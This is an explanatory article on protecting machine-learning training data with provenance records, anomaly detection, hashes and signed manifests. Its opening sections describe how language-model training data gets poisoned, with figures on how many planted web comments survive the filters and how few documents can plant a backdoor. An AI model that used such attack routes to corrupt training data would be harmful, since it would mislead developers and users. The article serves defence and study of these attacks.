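# Data provenance tracking and anomaly detection as defences for machine-learning training data

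## How training data is corrupted, and what the two defences look for

A machine-learning model learns from training data, a set of examples such as labelled images, web documents, or prompts paired with answers. The training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit these examples and uses little other information, so a fault in the examples tends to become a fault in the model. Some faults are deliberate, as in data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Other faults arise from the way people collect data. Bias is a systematic skew that makes a model treat some groups or subjects wrongly, whether or not anyone intended it.

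Two defences act on the data itself. Provenance tracking records where examples came from and what has happened to them since. Anomaly detection searches for examples that do not fit the rest. Whether either defence can find corruption depends on how it got into the data.

### From web page to trained model

Developers first train a language model, the kind of model that runs a chatbot, on a very large general collection of text, mostly web pages (pretraining). They later train it on a smaller, chosen set, such as prompts with good answers (fine-tuning). Many developers take pretraining text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages copied by an automated crawler.

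Outsiders can put text into that archive without breaking into anything, because many pages display words that their owner did not write. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted reader comment would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced the existing comments in the archived copies with short question-and-answer pairs of their own. Then they ran the pages through the open tools behind Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset. The tool that reduces a page to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages that remained, a language check let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, which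 makes 5.5% for the three filters together. The whole chain is a product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page therefore has only about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, but comments take little effort to post. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try some 190,000 random pages, or post roughly 6,300 comments if they already knew which pages accept them. The estimate could be too high, since a site with visible comments may still block crawlers, and it covers only one developer's filters. The same method can also rule out some routes, such as advertisements. Advertising networks load their content by script after a page opens, so a crawler that stores the raw page never records the advertisement.

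Labelled data passes through more hands, because people have to attach the labels or write the model answers, and developers often hire contractors to do this. A contractor can add noise through carelessness, or deliberately mislabel a chosen kind of example while doing the rest of the job properly. At the filtering stage, the attacker is more likely to be an employee with write access who adds examples after the checks have run or loosens a rule so that a particular source gets through.

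Poisoning can also enter through upstream models. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe developers who fine-tune a pretrained model from an untrusted source, and others who outsource the entire training job. In both cases the model can be faulty even if the developer's own data is clean. Models are now also used to rewrite training text, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the slanted claims kept their meaning.

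### What a poisoner wants, and how they go about it

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into three categories by aim. An indiscriminate attack does general damage, such as making a mail filter so unreliable that its users switch it off. A targeted attack causes a particular error, such as always sending one company's invoices to the spam folder. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A filter with a backdoor works normally until a message contains a certain odd phrase, and then it lets that message through regardless of its other content. Developers can miss a backdoor because a model that has one can still score well on ordinary tests.

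These categories come mostly from work on image classifiers, and they fit language models imperfectly. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were meant to make a model favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, when answering many kinds of questions. This attack has no trigger, and it targets a whole subject, whereas a textbook targeted attack covers a few inputs.

In the survey's notation, D is the clean dataset, D_p is the set of poisoned examples, and the developer unknowingly trains on D′ = D ∪ D_p. An attacker can fill D_p in several ways. The crudest is to change labels, such as labelling a spam message "legitimate". Another is to add new examples, as the commenter does. The subtlest is to alter an example slightly and leave its label correct. For example, the attacker can add a perturbation δ to an image of a dog, small enough that a person still sees a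 dog but chosen so that a model in training associates the image with something else.

Each method of corruption leaves a different trace. A changed label does not match the example's content. Added examples often arrive from a new source, close together in time, or with near-identical wording. A human reviewer sees nothing wrong with an altered example that has a correct label, so a detector has to look at fine detail in the pixels or at the representation, the list of numbers that a trained model computes internally for each example.

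An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the poisoned data to evade it. The developers of openly published datasets release their filtering tools, so anyone can test poisoned data against them before posting it.

### Why bias needs a different search

Poisoned examples are usually a minority of the dataset, and because they serve one purpose, they tend to share a source, a trigger or a target label. A detector can therefore compare each example with the majority, or look for a small group of unusually similar examples.

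Unintended bias shows neither of the signs that the two defences look for. If a collection of face photographs contains few older women, every photograph in it may still be genuine and correctly labelled, because the fault lies in the proportions. Comparing each photograph with the rest will not reveal the fault, because the collection as a whole is skewed. The few photographs of older women may even look like outliers, and a developer who deletes outliers will make the bias worse. Finding the bias requires a measure from outside the dataset, such as population figures or the model's error rate for each group. Bias is easier to defend against than a deliberate attack in one respect, because it does not change to avoid detection.

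A single developer can face both problems in the same body of text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of an open language model for European languages handled Russian-language web pages. They removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites discussed below. A list of addresses is enough to remove these sites, but it only catches the sites on it. Most of the remaining Russian pages come from within Russia's domestic legal environment, and the developers judged that these would teach the model systematically one-sided content, including justifications of the war against Ukraine. Such pages have no common owner and look normal beside one another. The developers filtered them by topic, which meant deciding for themselves what a fair picture would be.

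### The two defences

Provenance tracking records where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. This provenance record may cover a single example or a whole file. It lets a developer refuse a source before reading any of its content, check whether anything changed after collection, and compare data segments, which are groups of examples that share a value in the record, such as the same website, account or labelling contractor. If a model misbehaves later, the record also helps the developer decide where to look first. Its usefulness depends on how finely it divides the data. If it stores only a page's address, a developer cannot use it to separate an article from a stranger's comment under it, and has to judge both by the site's reputation. Graf and colleagues propose that developers treat comment sections separately from the main text, trust pages less if they have open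 posting forms, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to find what was added.

Anomaly detection does not require a record of where the examples came from. It scores each example by how far it departs from an expected pattern and flags those above a threshold. The pattern may come from the whole dataset, from the other examples with the same label, or from a trusted set, which is a small body of verified data. The weakness of this method is that it assumes poisoned examples look unusual, while a short, grammatical, slanted comment is much like the other comments on the web. Results from Dolma 3's filters hint at this difficulty, although the filters are designed to remove poor text and not to detect attacks. They passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant.

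### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose that a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 400 poisoned ones, and that a detector has flagged 1,296 examples. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Clean | 996 | 98,604 | 99,600 |
| Total | 1,296 | 98,704 | 100,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags (300 of 400, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags (996 of 99,600, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (300 of 1,296, or 23%).

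Precision depends heavily on how rare the poisoned examples are. If there were 40 instead of 400, with the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would flag 30 poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones. Precision would drop to about 3%, and a reviewer would have to read more than thirty flagged examples to find each poisoned one. Even a low false positive rate can therefore be unworkable on a web-sized collection, where 1% of a billion documents is ten million.

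The attack success rate measures the trained model's behaviour, which none of these figures do. It is how often the model does what the attacker wanted, for instance the share of trigger-bearing test inputs on which a backdoor fires. In the table, the detector has 75% recall and leaves 100 poisoned examples in the data. That would stop a backdoor that needs 150 examples to take hold, but not one that needs only 50. The number of poisoned examples left behind can therefore matter more than the share removed. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the model's size.

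An attack can also fade without being detected. Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models on web text with their slanted pairs mixed in, and measured how often each model gave the higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), poison amounting to 0.1% of the text raised that figure from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, with no attempt to remove the poison, then shrank the gap over a clean model from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the effect, 7.4 points out of 18.6. These runs don't show that large commercial models are safer still, because those models are far larger than any tested. The experiment also tested a preference between car makers rather than a backdoor, and the same paper cites work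 in which backdoors from pretraining survived later fine-tuning.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Much of the public evidence about "poisoned" chatbots concerns live search. A chatbot with a search tool answers from web pages it fetches when the user asks a question, whereas its training data may be a year old or more. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, recounts how a journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. No developer collects data, trains a large model and releases it in a day, so the page almost certainly arrived through search, despite the post's title. A citation to a bad website therefore shows only that the chatbot found the site, not that anyone changed the training data.

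The oldest famous case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is ambiguous in a related way. Microsoft released Tay, which was supposed to learn from conversation, on Twitter in March 2016 and soon shut it down because it was posting racist messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as PCWorld reported, but did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both repeated the phrases and learned them. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016) mentioned only users abusing Tay's "commenting skills". Cinà and colleagues count Tay as real-world poisoning. Users clearly affected a deployed system, but only learning would count as poisoning, and Microsoft's statements don't establish how much Tay learned and how much it merely repeated on command.

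The Pravda network has drawn far more investigation. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages, and by one estimate they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Because the network publishes so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspects that the articles are intended for web crawlers. In its announcement, the group called it likely that the articles are reaching training data, but did not report finding that they have.

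Tests of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims have produced different results. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, using three styles of prompt for each claim, one of them written to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim and 56 linked directly to Pravda articles. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) collected 416 answers from four chatbots using different prompts. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited the network, mostly while treating the claim as disputed. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for relying on obscure ones.

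Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable pages are scarce, because nearly all the citations came in response to very narrow questions. That seems a good explanation of what the search tools were doing, but it is less convincing as evidence that nobody is manipulating the chatbots. Filling a data void with false articles is an obvious way to manipulate them, and the researchers acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Neither audit separates search from training, so neither can show whether the network has altered a model.

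*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines the data most directly. It found that Common Crawl, a source developers draw on, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. To test whether a model had memorised such material, the investigators gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. They could not test for the Pravda network's own articles because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of them existed. However, the model reproduced almost verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It did the same with a press release from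 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from announcements by public-relations firms linked to Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese influence operation.

A different Russian operation, Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the same archive, and the investigators could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them; the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. DFRLab nonetheless states that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. The evidence shows only that a public archive contains propaganda and that a model had memorised some material from other publishers almost word for word. Nobody has yet shown that Pravda articles changed a deployed model's output when its search tool is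 off.

Blocking the Pravda network's web addresses only partly works. According to NewsGuard, the network keeps adding domains, and the claims it carries also reach the web through the outlets it copies. An earlier DFRLab investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources. If an editor has restated a claim in a Wikipedia article, blocking Pravda addresses won't remove it, because the article has Wikipedia's address.

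Some people openly poison data in protest. Nightshade is a tool that artists apply to their pictures before posting them. It makes changes that a person barely notices but that are meant to make the image harder for an image generator to learn from. It is one of the attacks that leave the label correct. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes it as part of a wider movement, some of whose members want to flood the web with misleading machine-written text. The article reports no measured effect on any deployed model, and notes that developers filter and clean their data before training. It suggests that specialised systems in hospitals or banks, with narrower datasets and fewer checks, may be easier to harm than the big chatbots the protesters are targeting.

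Poison Fountain, which began in 2026, is more organised. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* describes a group of industry insiders who ask website operators to insert links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers. Its source is anonymous and works for a major US technology company. The finding about small numbers of documents mentioned above inspired the project. According to Red Hot Cyber, the project's site has one ordinary link and one on the Tor anonymity network, and the project urges visitors to store and pass on the data. Neither account gives evidence that any of the data has entered a training set or changed a model. Developers can block the project's own addresses because they are public. Copies that volunteers repost on their own sites would be harder to exclude, because their provenance records would name the volunteers rather than the project.

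## What a data provenance record contains

A provenance record can be as short as a web address and a date, or it can cover every step from the original source to the final training file. Several current schemes build on PROV, a general provenance model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards.

### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or a single label. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as a web crawl or a round of labelling. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an entity or activity. W3C published the model in April 2013. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, W3C intended it for any field, from genomics to journalism.

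Suppose that an invented company, Harbour Data, sells a dataset of hotel reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative". It merged a new web crawl with an older dataset of its own, and then contractors labelled the result. In PROV's vocabulary, the main links are:

```
labelled reviews   wasGeneratedBy      labelling
labelling          wasAssociatedWith   contractors
labelling          used                merged reviews
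merged reviews     wasGeneratedBy      merging
merging            used                new crawl
merging            used                old dataset
```

Each line is an arrow from a product or activity to something it depended on, and together the arrows form a graph. If a model misjudges certain hotels, its developer can start at the labelled reviews and follow the arrows to the contractors, the crawl and the old dataset. If the developer then learns that the old dataset contains poisoned data, they can follow the arrows in reverse to find everything anyone made with it.

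The graph only narrows the search. Even if the merge used the old dataset, a particular review may not have come from it. PROV has a separate link for that, `wasDerivedFrom`, which somebody has to assert because it does not follow from the other links. Every line in the graph is an assertion by whoever wrote it, and its form does not show whether it is true.

### The Data Provenance Standards

The Data & Trust Alliance, a nonprofit consortium of large companies, developed its Data Provenance Standards for organisations that buy and share data. According to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), the working group collected use cases from 15 industries and refined the standards over more than 150 sessions. The group kept only the metadata it considered essential for establishing where a dataset came from, how it was created and whether a company may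 legally use it. The stated goals were business value and feasibility, so judging the standards solely as a defence against poisoning would be unfair.

Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight areas that provenance metadata covers: source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. These areas contain more specific fields, such as a unique identifier, the dates of creation and issue, and the places where a company stores and processes the data.

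The issuer of a dataset can differ from its original source. According to the CDP Institute, the standards require documentation of the legal entity that created the data, even when another organisation issues the dataset. Without this distinction, users could trust data from an unknown supplier because the reseller has a good reputation. The method field describes how the data was collected, generated or compiled. IBM considers this field important because data aggregators often leave these details out.

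IBM helped write the standards and tested them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how IBM asked its dataset developers and researchers to fill in the fields for several common types of dataset, then had its ethics specialists check the entries. IBM reported shorter review times but published no figures, and it acknowledged that other changes to its technology and processes had contributed. It recommended asking for the name of the privacy tool rather than whether data is anonymised, because a correct answer to the latter depends on several legal definitions. Similarly, for bias, an entry that gives the countries where reviewers live is easier to check than one that calls a dataset "representative".

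OASIS (2025), an open-standards organisation, announced that a new committee would develop version 1.0.0 into a formal technical standard. The committee's first public draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a deadline of 12 June for comments. CMS Critic's *Can You Trust Your AI Data* reported that the original proposals applied to whole datasets, not rows or tables.

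### Croissant

Croissant is a format, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons, for machine-readable descriptions of datasets. The paper that introduced it, *Croissant* (2024), describes it as a layer of metadata over data in any form. Training software can use the description to load the dataset.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (version 1.1, 29 January 2026) requires a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator, a publication date and a list of the files. It does not require an account of how the creator collected the data or which datasets it came from. Hashes, short codes that change if a file's contents change, are also optional. The specification strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers, but advises leaving them out for files that are still changing. In a collection of share prices with one file per year, the current year's file would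 have no hash until the year ended. This is sensible for ordinary updates, but it leaves the newest data without the protection of a hash.

A hash is also useless if nobody checks it. The specification's opening example has 32-character values in the field for SHA-256 hashes, although a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64 characters. This is probably a harmless slip, but software that checked the files against these values would reject them.

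The new version recommends PROV for describing provenance and allows it at several levels. A creator can record that a whole dataset derives from another, that a particular file came from a web crawl in October 2023, or that a program produced all the labels in one column. At the finest level, the creator can record who annotated each label. In the specification's example, each row of a table holds a label and the annotator's identifier, gender and age. A developer with such a table can separate one contractor's work from everyone else's.

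MLCommons (2026) says that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata and that version 1.1 makes chain-of-custody checks possible. The 700,000 figure is weak evidence of widespread provenance tracking, because a dataset can conform to the format with every provenance field empty. The same announcement says that Common Crawl, the public web archive, has adopted version 1.1. An entry can correctly attribute a file to Common Crawl without identifying who wrote the pages in it.

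### SPDX and datasheets

SPDX began as a format for listing a piece of software's components and their licences, so that companies could comply with the terms more easily. Companies later also used these lists to find every product that contained a faulty component. Version 3, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, added a dataset profile for describing training data. Its fields include the collection process, preprocessing, size, intended use, sensors, known bias and noise. SPDX can also link a model to the datasets used to train and test it, so if a supplier withdraws a dataset, a company with complete SPDX records can find the models that depend on it and the products that contain them. The field for known bias is unusual and welcome, but it can only record biases that the dataset's creator already knows about.

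Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are written for people to read. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists their parts as motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They cover bias in more detail than most machine-readable schemes do. For example, a datasheet records who collected the data, how much they were paid, over what period they worked, and which groups of people the dataset covers. It also records whether the creators kept the raw data. If they did, an auditor can repeat the processing and compare the result with the published file.

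A developer may train on hundreds of datasets. Even in the rare case that every creator has written a prose description of their dataset, hundreds of these are hard to search or combine. Mahari and colleagues propose "data provenance cards", structured files that a program generates and that developers can join when they merge datasets.

### A worked record

The following record describes Harbour Data's invented dataset. It does not follow any one scheme exactly.

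| Field | Entry | Manipulation or bias it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Harbour Reviews 2.0.0 | Two different files in circulation under the same version number |
| Issuer | Harbour Data Ltd, with a named contact | An upload by an impostor, if the contact does not recognise it |
| Source | 41,500 new reviews: 30,000 from site A, 9,000 from site B, 2,500 from site C | A site with a history of fake reviews; heavy reliance on site A's customers |
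| Collection date | 3–21 March 2026 | Text posted just before a predictable crawl; too few reviews of summer stays |
| Method | Crawler copied all public reviews; site B accepts posts without a booking | A route for outsiders to plant text; the absence of guests who do not post reviews |
| Licence | Labels under CC BY 4.0; review text under each site's terms | Careless repackaging, if the terms conflict with a parent's; skew from choosing only sources with permissive licences |
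| Annotators | 12 contractors (a01–a12), all living in Ireland, with written instructions | Deliberate mislabelling by one contractor, if each label has an identifier; a shared cultural reading of polite complaints |
| Parent datasets | Harbour Reviews 1.0, 20,000 reviews, with its hash | Poison or bias inherited from the older data |
| Transformations | Merged 61,500 reviews; removed 9,300 duplicates; removed 4,200 that were very short or not in English | Rows added between steps; loss of foreign guests' opinions |
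| Final count | 48,000 reviews | Insertions or deletions after the last step |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the final file | Any change to the file after Harbour computed the hash |
| Intended use | Sorting hotel reviews by sentiment | Bias from using the data for another purpose, such as judging restaurants |

The counts are useful because they have to add up. Harbour merged 20,000 old and 41,500 new reviews and removed 13,500, so the file should contain 48,000. If it contains 48,250, the extra 250 did not come from any recorded step. An attacker could avoid this discrepancy by replacing reviews instead of adding them, and then only the hash would reveal the change.

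The licence reveals little about poisoning, but choosing data by licence can introduce bias. In the datasets that Mahari and colleagues studied, those limited to non-commercial or academic use averaged 3.4 tasks and 4.2 sources, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 for those open to commercial use. A company that follows the licences may therefore end up with a narrower mixture. It will also have less text written by other models, which made up 45.5% of the restricted datasets and 12.8% of the commercial ones.

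### Records for a dataset and records for each example

The worked record mostly describes the dataset as a whole. A record for one review would show that account 5521 posted it on a certain page of site B on 2 March, that the crawler copied it on 4 March, and that contractor a07 labelled it positive.

Suppose that a07 deliberately reversed the labels for one hotel chain. The dataset record lists all twelve contractors but doesn't show who produced each label. If the company becomes suspicious, it has to recheck all 48,000 labels or throw the dataset away. If each label had a contractor identifier and the work was divided equally, the company could start with the 4,000 that a07 produced. The identifiers would also help it check for bias by comparing how contractors of different ages or backgrounds labelled the same reviews.

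Merging datasets can also lose provenance information. When the same review appears in both the old dataset and the new crawl, Harbour keeps one copy. If it records only the crawl as the source, that copy will remain even if Harbour later finds poisoned examples in the old dataset and deletes everything attributed to it. A complete example-level record must therefore list both sources.

Storage is a weak objection to recording such detail. At 200 bytes per record, a billion documents would need 200 gigabytes, and values that many examples share could take up less. Privacy is harder to deal with. A table of each contractor's gender, age and every judgement they made contains personal data, as does a table of reviewers' account names. Codes can replace the names, but the developer still has to control who can match the codes to people. The detail may also be impossible to obtain, since many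 web pages have no reliable record of who wrote each paragraph.

### What audits have found in existing records

Mahari and colleagues checked how well people fill in such records in practice. Their 2023 audit covered 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which together held 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, annotators gathered licence information from the accompanying paper and from GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, which host or catalogue datasets. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by permitted use and, where a dataset had several, used the strictest.

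| Compared with the audit | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site gave no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site's category matched the audit's | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site's category was too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The annotators themselves could find no licence for about 31% of the datasets. Much of the missing information therefore existed but was not on the sites where developers look for data.

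The figures for permissiveness combine wrong entries with empty ones. GitHub's 29% represents 544 datasets, and for 374 of these the site gave no licence although the datasets' authors had restricted use. Outright errors were more common on Hugging Face. Of the 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use, it listed 122 as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues blame contributors who mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. They also counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that this is disputed for people who did not generate the output themselves, so some of the errors depend on a legal judgement.

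The finding about sources matters more for poisoning, because a developer can't check a source that nobody has written down. The original source of a dataset was often lost or hard to find after several rounds of repackaging, and volunteers had to read about 500 papers to recover what they could. Even then, 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the creators had not identified. These were widely used collections that their creators had described in published papers, so obscure datasets may well have worse records.

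The Data Provenance Initiative, the group behind the audit, published two larger studies in 2024. *Consent in Crisis* examined 14,000 web domains that supply text to three large pretraining datasets, including C4, a filtered copy of part of Common Crawl. It found that in about a year, website owners had used robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, to restrict crawlers' access to roughly 5% of the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. The crawl date is therefore needed to determine what a site permitted at the time. The date also matters for bias, because a new crawl that follows these instructions will contain less text from well-maintained sites than an old one.

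The second study, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. Information about the sources had been lost from the records of the datasets built from them, and a warning about poisoned or skewed data could be lost in the same way.

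### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers to manage their training data with attention to its origin and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. They must also identify gaps in the data and examine it for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The required technical documentation includes the data's provenance and the cleaning methods, such as outlier detection. Article 15 calls for measures to prevent and detect data poisoning where appropriate.

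These duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products with their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, including large language models, and has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must keep documentation on the type, provenance and curation of their training data, which the EU's AI Office can request. Some open models are exempt from this requirement, but every developer must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary divides the content into public datasets, private datasets,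 crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data. For crawled pages, developers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took, and smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper may learn from this list whether a developer used its articles, but a small site with a few poisoned pages would probably fall below the cut-off.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The summary covers the sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. It also states when the developer collected the data, whether anyone cleaned or modified it, and whether synthetic data was used. A developer can meet these requirements without keeping records for individual examples.

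*AI Data Security* (2025) is closer to a defence against tampering than the two public summaries, which mainly serve copyright holders and consumers. The US agencies CISA and the NSA published this non-binding guidance with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies treat poisoned web data as a central risk. They recommend tracing data from its origin through the whole system and keeping the record in a cryptographically signed, append-only database, where users can add entries but cannot alter old ones. They also recommend using hashes to check stored data and digital signatures to confirm who approved each revision.

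### Whether such records could reveal poisoning

Whether a provenance record reveals an attack depends on where the attacker gets in. Suppose someone posts 250 fake reviews on site B shortly before Harbour's crawl. The crawler copies them, the contractors label them correctly, and every entry in the worked record is true. The counts add up and the hash matches. The method field contains a warning that site B accepts posts without a booking, but the warning applies equally to the 8,750 honest reviews from that site. This attack would almost certainly not show up in records with only the detail that the EU template and AB 2013 require.

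An employee who inserts the same reviews after the final filter is more likely to be caught, because the data will no longer match the recorded count and hash. But an employee who can also edit the record can change both entries to match. This is why the agencies' append-only database is useful, especially if different people control the record and the data.

Somebody else usually has to find the poison in a parent dataset first, because the parent field alone would not reveal it. Harbour can then use the field to learn that it has a problem, which it might otherwise never discover.

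Dataset-level records are considerably better at revealing bias than poison. Site A's large share, the March collection dates, the English-only filter and the contractors' common country are all properties of the whole dataset, so a careful reader could question them without seeing any reviews. To find poison, the reader would need fields that separate the poisoned part from the rest. An account name on each review would expose an attacker who posted all 250 poisoned reviews from one account, but would help much less against one who posted each from a different account.

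## Proving that data has not changed: hashes, signatures and snapshot timing

The hash in Harbour Data's provenance record can reveal swapped reviews that the counts would not show. Whether anyone notices a swap depends on when Harbour computed the hash, who could have edited the hash since, and whether the buyer checks the file against it before training.

### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives an unrelated one. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, but researchers can do this for MD5, an older function that some websites still use.

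Harbour computes the hash when it finishes the file, and a buyer computes it again on the copy that arrives. A mismatch shows that the two files differ, but not what changed or why. An interrupted download, a harmless change of format and an attack can all cause one. If Harbour posts the hash on the same web page as the file, an intruder can replace both, and the buyer's copy will still match the posted hash.

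Digital signatures close that gap. Harbour keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a signature from the private key and the hash of the provenance record. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. If the check fails, either the record has changed since Harbour signed it or the signature was made with a different key. The buyer also has to know that the public key is Harbour's, and usually relies on a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to Harbour. An employee who can use the private key can still sign a false record.

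A single hash for the whole file does not locate a change. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, does. Harbour hashes each review, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one value, the root, remains. For four reviews with hashes h₁ to h₄, where ∥ means joining two values end to end:

root = H( H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄) )

Harbour needs to sign only the root. If someone alters the third review, then h₃, the hash above it and the root all change, and a buyer who has the original tree can follow the mismatches down to that review. To prove that the third review belongs to the dataset without disclosing the others, Harbour gives the buyer the review, h₄ and H(h₁ ∥ h₂), and the buyer recomputes the root. The proof needs one hash per level, and each extra level doubles the number of examples the tree can hold, so a proof needs at most 16 hashes for Harbour's 48,000 reviews and 30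 for a billion documents.

Hash trees also let outsiders check an append-only log, the kind of store that the US agencies recommend for provenance records. The operator publishes the root at intervals. If the operator later rewrites an old entry, the entries no longer produce the root that other people saved.

### Microsoft's design for data, software and models

Training data circulates in many copies, rarely with more protection than an MD5 hash on a website, according to Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. The three Microsoft researchers adapted a system for authenticating news photographs and videos, and called the result VAMP. Its main component is the manifest, a signed provenance record that contains hashes of the thing it describes. Applied to Harbour's reviews, the process has five steps:

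1. Harbour finishes the dataset, computes the hashes, and signs a manifest. It can put the manifest inside the file or keep it separately, which avoids breaking training software that expects the old format.
2. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their code and packages.
3. The model's developer checks every signature, recomputes every hash, and trains only if they all match.
4. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model, with pointers to the manifests of the data and software.
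5. The user checks the model against its manifest before running it.

For a small dataset, one hash of the whole file is enough. For a large one, Stokes and colleagues divide the file into chunks of fixed length and hash each, so several computers can share the checking. They can also hash each minibatch, the group of examples that the training software processes together, and recheck the data during training. This is awkward because developers usually find the best minibatch size by experiment, and Harbour would have to compute a separate set of hashes for each size they might try.

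The pointers in step 4 do the same job as the arrows in a PROV graph, except that a signature protects them from later editing. VAMP also records each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that preserves the order of publication, because signers can backdate a signature by setting back their clock. An employee who altered the reviews and signed them again would leave a second, later entry in the ledger.

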